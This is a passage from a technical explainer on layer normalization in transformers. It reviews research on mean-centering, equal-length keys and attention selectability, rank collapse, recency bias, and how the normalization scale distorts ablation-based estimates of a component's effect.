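The a in the numerator comes from the residual connection. As training continues, ρ grows without bound, roughly as the square root of the number of training steps, so ρXXᵀa becomes much larger than a. In the limit, each pass is exactly one step of the power method.

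For comparison, Wu and colleagues train a single layer without normalization and give it more help by using the correct result of one power step as the target. The corresponding quantity, γ, settles at a finite value, and the error never reaches zero. With normalization, the same training brings the error arbitrarily close to zero.

The difference shows when the trained layer runs in a loop. Each pass of the power method multiplies the error by λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest distinct eigenvalues. Without normalization, the factor is (1 + γλ₂)/(1 + γλ₁). For eigenvalues of 4 and 2 and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 0.5 for the power method and 0.67 without normalization, so after ten passes the error without normalization is around 18 times as large. Experiments with 16-dimensional data show the same pattern.

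The theorem covers only a simplified transformer, with no softmax in the attention, no MLPs, and normalization that doesn't center. It also assumes that the training data are unit vectors whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, and that training uses exact average gradients and starts from specially chosen weights.

For a query of unit length, a layer without normalization has weights that cancel the leftover a and output XXᵀa exactly, but gradient descent never moves toward them from the chosen starting point. The result therefore concerns only what training finds from that point.

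In the trained model, normalization changes the length of the vector but not its direction, and everything else in the layer acts linearly on that vector. If one removed the normalization after training, the final vector would be longer but would point the same way. The direction is the answer to the problem, and it comes from the attention layer. Normalization helped during training by making the loss independent of the output's length, which made it possible to learn a large ρ.

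### From capacity to use

Merrill and Sabharwal say that their constructions do not imply that transformers can learn to work this way. Ni and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. Every layer of a language model also has MLPs and a softmax, which are easier sources of nonlinearity, so training is unlikely to build a nonlinear function out of normalization.

The width of a language model's stream is another obstacle. Winsor's fold works because the shift is twice as long as the vectors it moves. In a language model, the two coordinates would share the stream with hundreds or thousands of others, all of which count toward the length. Suppose the rest of the stream has a length of 10. After the same shift by 2, the first coordinate comes out as 0.100 for very cold, 0.195 for typical and 0.287 for very hot. The fold has disappeared, because these values are in their original order and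 almost evenly spaced. To restore it, the model would have to make the two coordinates large enough to dominate the stream, or make the rest of the stream very small.

Evidence from trained language models is thin. The best models to examine would be those without MLPs, where softmax and normalization are the only nonlinearities. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traces how one such model predicts repeated argument names in the documentation of Python functions. The researchers seriously considered whether the model was using LayerNorm in its algorithm. They describe a mechanism of attention heads that build on one another's output, including one that works out positions from the causal mask (the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones). Normalization is not among the mechanism's main features. But the circuit recovers at most half of the model's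 performance, so the researchers may have missed something.

A commenter on Winsor's post believed that researchers had found small transformers using LayerNorm for nontrivial computation, but only vaguely recalled where.

Two other results are weak evidence against such use. Content and position share one scale at each token, so a change in content alters how strongly position affects attention. If models exploited this coupling, ignoring it should badly distort their attention patterns. *Positional kernels of attention heads* approximates the keys to separate content from position, and this typically shifts only about 5 percent of the attention. The paper concludes that the model mostly learns to mitigate the mixing.

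The other result concerns the task of working out that Mary receives the bag when John gives it away. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a one-layer model with two attention heads, no MLPs and no normalization solves it perfectly. This shows that the task can be done without normalization, but a model trained only for this task provides little evidence about how a general language model does it.

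Nobody has yet shown a fold or a layer-norm hash in a trained language model. Researchers have reported simpler uses of normalization in these models, which don't require it to act as a general-purpose activation function. Brody and colleagues argue that it helps attention select keys, and other researchers have found neurons that adjust a model's confidence by changing the final scale.

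## Whether subtracting the mean matters

Brody and colleagues argue that centering, the linear part of layer normalization, gives attention an easy way to weight all tokens equally. They multiply the query and key matrices together, so in their terms token j's "key" is its normalized vector, and token i's "query" is the vector whose dot product with that key gives the score. Centering makes every key orthogonal to the all-ones direction, so a query along that direction scores zero with every key. A softmax over n equal scores gives each token a weight of 1/n, so the head outputs the average of the values.

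Averages are useful for counting. For example, averaging the values over the sequence a, a, b, b, b, c, c gives three sevenths of b's value plus two sevenths each of a's and c's, so a later layer can identify the most frequent letter.

### With gain and bias

Brody and colleagues leave out gain and bias. In a real layer, these tilt and shift the hyperplane, so the keys are no longer orthogonal to the all-ones direction. But another direction takes over its role. Write z for the vector after division, so that the key is γ ⊙ z + β, and let α be the vector of inverse gains, (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d). Then

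α · (γ ⊙ z + β) = (z₁ + … + z_d) + (β₁/γ₁ + … + β_d/γ_d)

The first bracket is zero because of centering, and the second is the same for every token. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) reaches the same result geometrically, by showing that every output of LayerNorm, minus the bias, is orthogonal to α. A query along α therefore gives all keys the same score. That score is usually not zero, but softmax assigns equal attention whenever all the scores are equal.

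With gains of (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and biases of (0, 0.5, 0, 0), α is (0.5, 1, 2, 1). The vector (3, 1, −1, 5) from earlier becomes the key (0.894, 0.053, −0.671, 1.342), and the vector (0, 0, 0, 4) becomes the key (−1.155, −0.077, −0.289, 1.732). Up to rounding, both keys have a dot product of 0.5 with α.

If one of the gains is zero, α doesn't exist, but equal scores are easier to produce. The coordinate with zero gain equals its bias for every token, so a query along it scores all tokens equally. This also works in RMSNorm, because a zero gain makes the coordinate constant across tokens with or without centering.

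### The majority experiment

Brody and colleagues tested their claim on a counting task. They trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and a width of 8 to name the most frequent of 20 token types in a sequence of 50, using 80,000 sequences for training and 20,000 for testing. They did ten runs with standard LayerNorm and ten with a version that doesn't subtract the mean, each from a different random seed. Both versions learned the task, but the one without mean subtraction needed three times as many training steps.

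Brody and colleagues also tracked the angle between the queries and the all-ones direction. With centering, this angle shrank during training, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to use the geometry.

The angle would shrink in any case, though. A query is the sum of a part p along the all-ones direction and a remainder r. When the keys are centered, p doesn't affect any score, so a head that learns to attend equally only has to make r small. If p stays at length 1 and r shrinks from 2 to 0.2, the angle falls from 63 to 11 degrees. The measurement therefore can't distinguish a head that aligns its queries with the all-ones direction from one that only makes its scores small.

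The comparison may also have changed more than the centering. According to the paper, the version without centering divides x, rather than x − μ**1**, by the standard deviation σ, which is not quite RMSNorm. Its outputs differ in length. For example, it maps (3, 1, −1, 5) to a vector of length 2.7 and (13, 11, 9, 15) to one of length 10.9, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm would map both to vectors of length 2. Unequal lengths also affect attention, so they may have caused some of the slowdown.

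### Other ways to attend equally

An attention head can give all keys equal scores without centering. If its merged query-key matrix is zero, every score is zero whatever the keys are, and a head with small random weights starts training close to that state.

Centering is linear, so a model can also learn to do it in a linear layer before the normalization, as Brody and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that building centering into the normalization still helped on the majority task, but that result concerns how fast a model learns and is only weak evidence of what a trained model needs.

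Any fixed direction would work as well as the all-ones direction, provided the keys are all orthogonal to it, which leaves them one fewer dimension. Brody and colleagues themselves ask why the keys should be orthogonal to the all-ones vector and not to a learned one that differs from layer to layer.

They also report that the effects of LayerNorm's geometry show up mainly in small models. They guess that gradient descent finds other ways to compute a majority when it has more dimensions. Width also matters because a random vector of width d has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along the all-ones direction. That is 12.5 percent at a width of 8 but only about 0.02 percent at a width of 4,096, so subtracting the mean may change the vectors in a wide model very little.

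### How much there is to subtract

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, examined whether subtracting the mean matters in trained language models. They note that it permanently removes information, because LayerNorm subtracts a different mean for each token and no fixed gain and bias can restore it, whereas batch normalization subtracts a constant that the learned bias can put back. They thought a large component along the all-ones direction would justify subtracting the mean.

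They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the all-ones direction and the vectors that enter each normalization. At exactly 90 degrees, the mean is zero and centering does nothing. For comparison, the last column shows how far the angle typically is from 90 degrees for a random vector of the model's width.

| Model | Normalization | Width | Average angle | Spread | Random direction |
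|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.48° | 3.20° | 1.43° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.63° | 1.84° | 1.27° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.88° | 1.84° | 1.27° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.74° | 1.68° | 0.90° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.27° | 1.58° | 0.90° |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.47° | 0.15° | 0.90° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.01° | 0.15° | 0.90° |

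In six of the seven models, centering has almost nothing to remove. It removes a share of a vector's squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the vector and the all-ones direction. In GPT-J that angle averages 88.74 degrees, which gives a share of 0.05 percent. The two Llama models never subtract a mean, but their vectors are also nearly orthogonal to the all-ones direction.

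GPT-2 XL is the exception, because its vectors have a negative mean that makes up about 4 percent of their squared length. LayerNorm brings their average angle with the all-ones vector back to about 90 degrees. Gupta and colleagues mention this model but still conclude that centering is redundant at inference because there is nothing to remove. That conclusion, at least as stated, is wrong for GPT-2 XL, since simply deleting the step would change the model's computation.

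In the published version of the paper, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) add a controlled comparison. They trained GPT-2-style models of four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm, on the same data with the same settings. In both versions of the largest model, the average angle to the all-ones direction was 90 degrees at every checkpoint examined. The angles to two randomly chosen vectors also averaged 90 degrees, so the all-ones direction seems no different from a random one.

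The small mean component is more informative about RMSNorm models than about LayerNorm models. In a pre-norm model, LayerNorm subtracts the mean before any layer uses it, so the loss doesn't push the mean up or down during training. In an RMSNorm model, training could have produced a large component along the all-ones direction, but apparently it didn't. Even a small component can carry information, so finding out whether this one does would require deleting it and measuring the loss.

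After the normalization that precedes attention, the vectors of Llama-3-8B are at an average of 90.15 degrees to the all-ones direction, with a spread of 0.15 degrees. So even though their means have not been subtracted, a query along that direction will give all keys nearly the same score, unless the query is very long.

### Moving the subtraction into the weights

Centering the weights of a trained LayerNorm model converts it to RMSNorm exactly, however large the mean is, so the conversion works for GPT-2 XL as well as for Pythia.

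The conversion requires every input to a normalization to have a mean of zero, including the embeddings. Guo and colleagues count 25 LayerNorms in each of the versions of GPT-2, OPT, Phi and ViT that they examined. All 25 can be converted, but only after the embeddings are centered. In VMamba, a vision network built on state-space layers instead of attention, 36 of 51 can be converted. Centering the embeddings adds no work at inference because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it can be done in advance. *GLF-Q* (2026), a method for running vision transformers at lower numerical precision, includes the conversion as a step and centers the image-patch embedding, the position embeddings and the classification token along with the output weights.

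The time this saves depends on normalization's share of the total running time. Guo and colleagues measured their speedups of 2 to 12 percent on an A100 GPU with sequences of 1,024 tokens. In separate tests on the same kind of GPU, finding and rewriting the weights took less than a tenth of a second per model. Jiang and colleagues found that normalization takes less than 1 percent of inference time in models the size of GPT-3 XL and larger. When they ran the matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, that share rose to 10 percent for GPT-3 XL, and the conversion saved 4 percent.

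The converted model produces the same normalized vectors as the original. Before gain and bias, their coordinates still sum to zero, and a query along α still attends to every token equally. So if a trained model uses the geometry that Brody and colleagues describe, the converted model can use it too without subtracting a mean at run time, because its weights keep the residual stream's component along one direction at zero.

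### What centering contributes to learning

One can also move centering into the weights during training. Guo and colleagues keep the original weight matrix but compute with a copy whose columns are centered, and pass the gradient back to the original through the same centering step. Training then follows the same path as with LayerNorm. Jiang and colleagues do the same, and warn that updating the converted weights directly could change how fast and how stably the model trains.

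Dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, breaks this equivalence. The coordinates of (1, −1, −3, 3) sum to zero, but if dropout zeroes the last one, they sum to −3. Dropout is off at inference, so this problem occurs only in training.

Guo and colleagues compared LayerNorm, plain RMSNorm, and RMSNorm with centered weights. On a small translation dataset, plain RMSNorm fell behind the other two after the first 100 epochs, and LayerNorm finished slightly ahead. On news classification, both centered versions did better than plain RMSNorm during training. But an image classifier's accuracy was 57.3 percent with LayerNorm, 57.1 with plain RMSNorm and 57.8 with centered weights, averaged over only three runs. When a 350-million-parameter language model was fine-tuned, plain RMSNorm had a slightly lower test loss than LayerNorm, 0.253 against 0.255, while RMSNorm with centered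 weights reached 0.243. Centering therefore did not help consistently across these experiments.

They also trained MLPs of 6 to 100 layers, adding residual connections to the two deepest, and found that LayerNorm kept the length of the vectors entering the last layer within a narrower range than RMSNorm did. They see this as a practical benefit worth preserving. But all of these networks reached 100 percent training accuracy, so the steadier lengths didn't affect whether they could fit the data.

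*Bug or Feature²* proposes a way centering could matter. Activation functions such as ReLU and GELU have outputs that are positive on average. The paper proves that in ReLU networks this makes the first gradient steps push weights toward negative values on average, and its experiments show the same drift with GELU and SiLU. The drift makes more of the inputs to the next activation function negative, and ReLU sets those to zero. The paper argues that centering suppresses the drift and that RMSNorm does not.

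The clearest evidence that subtracting the mean keeps the inputs to activation functions from being mostly negative comes from an image network with batch normalization. About 43 percent of those inputs were negative, compared with 60 to 80 percent in most other networks. The evidence for LayerNorm is much weaker. In a small MLP with ReLU, 68.6 percent of the inputs were negative with LayerNorm and 68.4 percent with RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. This may be because batch normalization centers each neuron over many examples, whereas LayerNorm centers across the neurons for one example, so an individual neuron can still be negative on average. RMSNorm also gave this MLP higher accuracy than LayerNorm with all six activation functions tested, for instance 48.4 against 42.3 percent with GELU.

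The strongest evidence that centering helps learning still comes from the majority task, in a model eight dimensions wide. In larger networks the differences are small, and they sometimes favor centering and sometimes favor omitting it. Most current language models omit it with no apparent loss of quality. A trained pre-norm model with LayerNorm doesn't need the subtraction once its weights and embeddings have been centered.

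## Whether equal-length keys widen what attention can select

Brody and colleagues also argue that without normalization, some keys can never get the highest attention score, whatever the query, and that dividing by the scale removes this limit by giving all keys the same length. RMSNorm also divides by the scale, so this claim, unlike the one about centering, applies to most current language models.

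### Keys that no query can pick out

"Key" again means the whole vector that enters the attention layer, before any head projects it. Take four keys in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0.1, 0.1). The last one lies inside the triangle that the other three form, so it is a weighted average of them:

(0.1, 0.1) ≈ 0.367 · (1, 0) + 0.367 · (0, 1) + 0.267 · (−1, −1)

The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. A score is a dot product with the query, so the score of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no query gives (0.1, 0.1) the highest score.

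A key k strictly inside the hull can't even tie for the highest score unless the query q is zero. Adding εq to k, for a small enough ε > 0, keeps it inside the hull and raises its score by ε|q|². The raised score still can't exceed the largest score among the other keys, so k's original score must be lower than that largest score.

If all the keys have the same length r and the query is one of them, k, then k scores r². A key at an angle θ to k scores r² cos θ, which is smaller unless the two keys are identical. Every key therefore gets the highest score for at least one query, so none is inside the convex hull of the others.

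Here is what happens to the four keys when one divides each by its length:

| Key | Score for the query (1, 1) | Key scaled to length 1 | Score for the query (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | (−0.707, −0.707) | −1.414 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 |

RMSNorm would scale the keys to length √2, which multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The argument also holds with gain and bias, unless a gain is zero. Dividing each coordinate of the query by the corresponding gain cancels the gain, and the bias adds the same amount to every key's score.

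*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) describes the same fact geometrically. The highest score goes to the key with the smallest value of |q − k|² − |k|². This is the key nearest to the query when all keys have the same length, but when lengths differ, the second term favors longer keys.

### An experiment in eight dimensions

To see whether such keys occur in practice, Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with the GPT-2 architecture and a width of 8 for 50,000 steps on Wikipedia. They then ran it on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and counted the vectors entering each attention layer that no query could select.

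They used a method that Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* to find words that a model can never rank first. To test a key, the method first uses that key as the query. If another key scores higher, the method reflects the query across the boundary where the two keys score equally and tries again. If this fails too many times, a slower linear program either finds a suitable query or proves that none exists.

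| Unselectable keys | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without scaling | 51.0% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| Model with LayerNorm, before normalization | 44.8% | 28.5% | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Model with LayerNorm, after normalization | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the theorem, so they are mainly a check on the code. The other numbers show that in a model this narrow, a large share of the vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others.

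The model with scaling also learned faster and reached a lower loss on both training and test data. Brody and colleagues connect this to the unselectable keys, but removing the division also changes how sharp attention is and how gradients flow, and LayerNorm's inventors introduced it to speed up training. The loss curves can't separate these effects. The paper also describes the comparison model as lacking scaling in one place and as lacking LayerNorm in another, so it is unclear what was removed.

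Brody and colleagues also print sentences from movie reviews with the unselectable words marked, among them "talent", "fun" and "entertainment". In a sentiment classifier trained without LayerNorm, "emotional" and "laugh" were also unselectable. Attending to these words would probably help a model judge a review, but the examples don't show that the classifier misjudged any of the reviews because it couldn't select them.

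### Wider models

Brody and colleagues expect scaling to matter less in wide models, because a vector is less likely to fall inside the convex hull of others in higher dimensions. A rough calculation supports them. It uses unnormalized keys drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, with one key serving as its own query. In 8 dimensions, each other key has about a 1.1 percent chance of scoring higher, so about 11 in 1,000 do. In 64 dimensions, that chance is about 2 in 100 billion, so the key almost certainly gets the highest score even though the keys differ in length.

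The best evidence from trained models, whose vectors aren't random, points the same way. A model's output layer scores each vocabulary entry by a dot product, just as attention scores each key, and typically has tens of thousands of entries. Grivas and colleagues searched the output layers of 7 language models and 143 translation models, with 256 to 1,024 dimensions, for entries that could never score highest. They found such entries in only 13 models, all translation models, and the entries were mostly rare and noisy tokens.

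### What a single head reads

The theorem applies to the full vector, but an attention head first projects each vector to far fewer dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, the vectors have 768 dimensions, and each head projects them to 64. Vectors of equal length can have different lengths after projection, and some can end up inside the convex hull of the others.

The scaled keys from the example show this. Suppose a head reads only the first coordinate, so the four keys become 1, 0, −0.707 and 0.707. Only the largest and smallest values can get the highest score, 1 with a positive query and −0.707 with a negative one. The head therefore can't select the fourth key, which scaling had made selectable, or (0, 1), which was selectable even before scaling. Another head that reads the direction (1, 1) could still select the fourth key.

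A key inside the hull stays inside after projection, because a linear map turns a weighted average of vectors into the same weighted average of the projected vectors. So a vector that is unselectable at the full width is unselectable for every head, while a selectable one may become unselectable after projection. The zeros in the table therefore hold for individual heads only if each head reads all the dimensions that the vectors occupy. The paper doesn't give the number of heads. With two heads, each would normally have read only four dimensions.

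Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show that pre-norm can interfere with heads that need only part of the vector. A head that attends to the previous token, for example, needs only the part that encodes position. Suppose this part has length 3 at every token, and the rest of the vector, orthogonal to it, has length 4 at one token and 6 at another. The whole vectors then have lengths 5 and 6.71. Scaling both to length 1 shrinks the position parts to 0.6 and 0.447, so the head receives keys of unequal length even though the position parts started out equal. Menary and colleagues prove that this interference disappears only if every part that a head reads separately has a constant length and is orthogonal to the other parts.

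A longer key can take attention from the intended one. If the query points in the same direction as the intended key, a competing key 24 degrees away gets a higher score once it is 10 percent longer. To find out how often this might happen, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on addition problems and added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and values. At a noise level of 11 percent, 1 percent of the sharply focused attention patterns switched to another token. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at noise levels of 7.5 and 5.5 percent. The noise was artificial, and they say they did not observe the interference itself.

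The obvious remedy is to normalize after the projection. All of a head's keys then have the same length in the space where the head compares them, and the theorem applies to each head directly. Menary and colleagues trained such a model, which normalizes queries, keys and values after the projection:

| Accuracy per token | Pre-norm | Normalization after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like those in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
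| Intermediate complexity | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Higher complexity | 66.7% | 46.8% |

Making every key selectable for every head did not improve this model, which generalized worse with the change. The change also fixed the lengths of queries and values, so equal-length keys may not have caused the worse generalization. Still, if unselectable keys were a serious handicap for pre-norm heads, making them selectable would probably have brought some gain.

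### Short keys in trained models

Some evidence about the keys in trained heads comes from work on saving memory, where engineers discard the stored keys and values of earlier tokens that seem likely to get little attention. *Q-Filters* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that tokens with shorter keys tend to get more attention. In that earlier study, keeping only the shortest half of the keys preserved the models' performance.

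So keys do differ in length after projection, and heads often select the short ones. In the example, the short key (0.1, 0.1) was unselectable because the other keys surrounded it. A short key that isn't surrounded can be selected without any scaling. For the query (−1, 0), the keys (3, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 0) score −3, −3 and −1, so the short key gets the highest score.

Trained heads seem closer to this second arrangement. According to *KeyDiff* (2025), most keys in a head have similar lengths and point in roughly the same direction, and most scores are small and negative. The keys that differ most from the average direction get the most attention. If nearly all the keys are on one side of the origin, a key near the origin is at the edge of the hull.

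### Whether heads need one top key

An unselectable key can still get a substantial share of the attention, but always less than half, because some other key gets more. This limit doesn't hinder a head that averages over many tokens. *ChampionKV* (2026) finds that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B put most of their attention on a few tokens, while others spread it over many.

Some known mechanisms need a head to pick out one token. An induction circuit, which continues "Harry" with "Potter" if that pair occurred earlier in the text, depends on a head that attends to the previous token. If interference made this head attend elsewhere, the circuit would copy the wrong word.

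In Menary and colleagues' addition model, heads with spread-out attention were more sensitive to noise in the lengths. Adding only 1 percent noise to all lengths in all layers reduced the model's accuracy by at least 10 percent. Most of this loss came from attention patterns in which every token had less than 70 percent of the weight, while patterns with at least 95 percent on one token were stable. Menary and colleagues caution that spread-out patterns may be more common or occur in more important layers.

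A model without normalization could also make an important key selectable by lengthening it in an earlier layer. Svete and colleagues point out that if numbers have a fixed number of bits, an MLP can even reproduce normalization by looking up the result in a table. But this assumes the MLP can be any size, and the table for a vector with hundreds of coordinates would be astronomically large.

Equal length also doesn't guarantee that a key can score higher than the others by a useful margin. With the layer-norm hash, whose vectors all have length 1, the gap can be tiny. For whole numbers up to T, *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) guarantees that the right key's score exceeds any other's by at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²), which is about 2.5 billionths at T = 100.

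The theorem describes a real property of the inputs to attention, and in the eight-dimensional models it affects 22 to 51 percent of the keys, depending on the layer and the model. For models of ordinary width, nobody has shown that keys would become unselectable without normalization, or that attention heads would perform worse if they did.

### Averaging over many layers

Convex hulls also constrain attention's output, because a head outputs a weighted average of the values, which lies inside their hull. In a network made only of attention layers, each layer averages the previous layer's averages, so the token vectors become more and more alike. Researchers call this rank collapse because the rows of the matrix of token vectors eventually become identical. An earlier paper suggested that LayerNorm does nothing to prevent it.

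*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) analyzes attention with LayerNorm treated as division by length only, and without residual connections or MLPs. It shows that tokens still converge to a common point exponentially fast if every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects vectors, but that they need not converge with other value matrices.

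Their counterexample has two tokens in two dimensions. The first token attends only to itself, and the second attends equally to both. The value matrix turns (a, b) into (a, wa + b), with w greater than 1. Take w = 2, put the first token at (0, 1), where it stays, and start the second at (−1, 0):

| After layer | Second token with normalization | Second token without normalization |
|---|---|---|
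| 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.707, −0.707) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (−0.533, −0.846) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 3 | (−0.505, −0.863) | (−0.125, 0.125) |
| Limit | (−0.5, −0.866) | (0, 1) |

Without normalization, averaging halves the second token's first coordinate at every layer, so the coordinate shrinks toward zero and the token converges to the first one. With normalization, the division restores the length lost to averaging. The value matrix then keeps producing a component that cancels the first token's pull, and the two tokens stay 150 degrees apart.

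Wu and colleagues extend this to more tokens and dimensions. With suitable weights, the token vectors can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full, and a whole region of starting points avoids complete collapse. The weights are again chosen by hand. In their simulations, the regions of starting points that led to full-rank arrangements were fairly small, and they think a model needs MLPs to move tokens around freely.

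They also ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through versions of BERT, an older language model. In randomly initialized networks, the distance between token vectors shrank to zero with attention alone but stayed well above zero with LayerNorm added. This comparison makes LayerNorm look somewhat more effective than it is, because the distance also shrinks if all the vectors merely get shorter, which normalization prevents by construction. In the pretrained network, LayerNorm prevented collapse together with other components, such as residual connections. In pretrained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, the token vectors kept their full rank but pointed in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers.

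### A preference for recent tokens

Averaging also leaves a trace of position, and normalization changes what later attention layers can do with it. Suppose that the first layer averages each token with all earlier ones, and that the original vectors y₁, y₂ and y₃ are orthogonal and of length 1. The outputs are y₁, (y₁ + y₂)/2 and (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/3, with lengths of 1, 0.707 and 0.577. If the second layer uses plain dot products as scores, the third token scores the others like this:

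| Score of token 3 with | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalization | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Outputs scaled to length 1 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 1 |

A later token's average shares more terms with the third token's average, but it is also shorter, and without normalization these two effects cancel exactly. Dividing by the length removes the effect of the shorter average, so the score rises toward the most recent token.

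Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, prove a version of this for the second layer of a network with no learned weights and no position information except the causal mask. Each token attends mostly to itself in the first layer, so there is little mixing. When they simulated ten random vectors in 64 dimensions, the preference for recent tokens was almost invisible, contrary to their expectation. It became clear when they gave all the vectors a common component that made up half of each vector's squared length. Token embeddings in trained models also tend to point in similar directions, so this case is more realistic. Residual connections weakened the preference but did not remove it.

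Without LayerNorm, the deeper layers of the same simulation increasingly favored the first tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes a related advantage for early tokens: their influence accumulates over many layers because every later token can attend to them. This advantage is compatible with the recency result. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that the recency result concerns the order of attention scores within a layer, while the advantage of early tokens concerns their total influence on the output.

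Kim and colleagues did not study learned weights, MLPs or multiple heads. They also left out rotary position encoding, which most current models use to represent position in attention, so nobody knows how much of the recency bias in those models comes from normalization.

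## How large the error is when the scale is held fixed

Holding the scale fixed ignores a component's effect on the number that divides everything else in the stream. Rushing and Nanda came across this effect while studying self-repair, in which the rest of a model makes up for part of the loss when researchers remove a component. They had expected later attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair, but the final normalization did some of it.

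### A small change times a large logit

Rushing and Nanda start with a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP sublayers run side by side on the same input. Only the final normalization comes after such a head. Let S be the scale before they replace the head's output and S′ the scale afterward. Leaving biases aside, the logit of the correct next token changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

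where ΔD is the change in the head's fixed-scale effect. To see why, write the original logit as w·x/S, where x is the centered final stream and w is the token's row of the output matrix. If the head's output changes by h, the new logit is w·(x + h)/S′. This equals S/S′ times the sum of w·x/S, which is the original logit, and w·h/S, which is ΔD. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head gives a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. It would fall by 0.5 if the scale were held fixed, so the 2 percent change in scale offsets 58 percent of the head's effect.

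If S/S′ were about 1.034, removing the head would leave the logit unchanged, and the head would appear to contribute nothing. At 1.05, removing it would raise the logit by about 0.23. In general, the error from holding the scale fixed is S/S′ − 1 times the logit that remains after subtracting the head's share. A component with a fixed-scale effect of zero can still change the logits through the scale, which is how entropy neurons adjust a model's confidence.

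Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it does change the first term of the formula. Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits so that their average over the vocabulary is zero, which makes a logit of 15 mean 15 above average.

### How often the scale falls

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model with the parallel design. They ran a million tokens through the model and replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), its average output (mean ablation) or a vector of zeros (zero ablation). The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66 percent of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation.

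The selected tokens were the 2 percent on which the head had the largest fixed-scale effect. This is a reasonable way to study what a head does, since most heads have little effect on most tokens. But it also favors tokens where the scale changes a lot, because when a head strongly promotes the correct token, its output tends to point in the same direction as the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda also chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages can't be taken as typical of heads in general.

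Token selection doesn't explain the whole effect. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation reduced the norm of the final residual stream by around 5 percent across all tokens. Zero-ablating one last-layer head could also raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been promoting that token. In this model, only the final normalization can cause this. The choice of ablation matters more for some heads than others. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two methods for one head, but all three had similar effects for another.

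### What the 30 percent measures

Removing a head in an earlier layer also changes the outputs of later heads and MLPs. Rushing and Nanda add up the changes in those components' fixed-scale effects and attribute the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. Across several models, again on the top 2 percent of tokens for each head, they estimate that share at around 30 percent.

They introduce this figure as possibly 30 percent of self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's original fixed-scale effect. For each token, they divide the repair due to normalization by that effect. In the example above, that would be 0.29 divided by 0.5, or 58 percent. Normalization's share of the total repair could be larger or smaller.

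Rushing and Nanda also set every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 100 percent to 100 before averaging, because the unclipped averages were too extreme to interpret. Clipping can create an apparent effect where the true average is zero. For example, if normalization restored 60 percent of the head's contribution on half the tokens and took away another 60 percent on the other half, the clipped average would be 30 percent. Rushing and Nanda mention another possible explanation, that the repair exceeds the head's whole effect in about 30 percent of cases. They call the number directional. The scale accounts for a noticeable part of what happens when one removes a head, but the 30 percent figure is too rough to use as a correction factor.

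### Half the effect in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, without restricting the tokens to those where a head is most active. They computed each head's fixed-scale effect on the correct token's logit. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the scale, and recorded the actual change in the logit. The average gap between the two was 49 percent of the average size of the actual change, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 66 percent.

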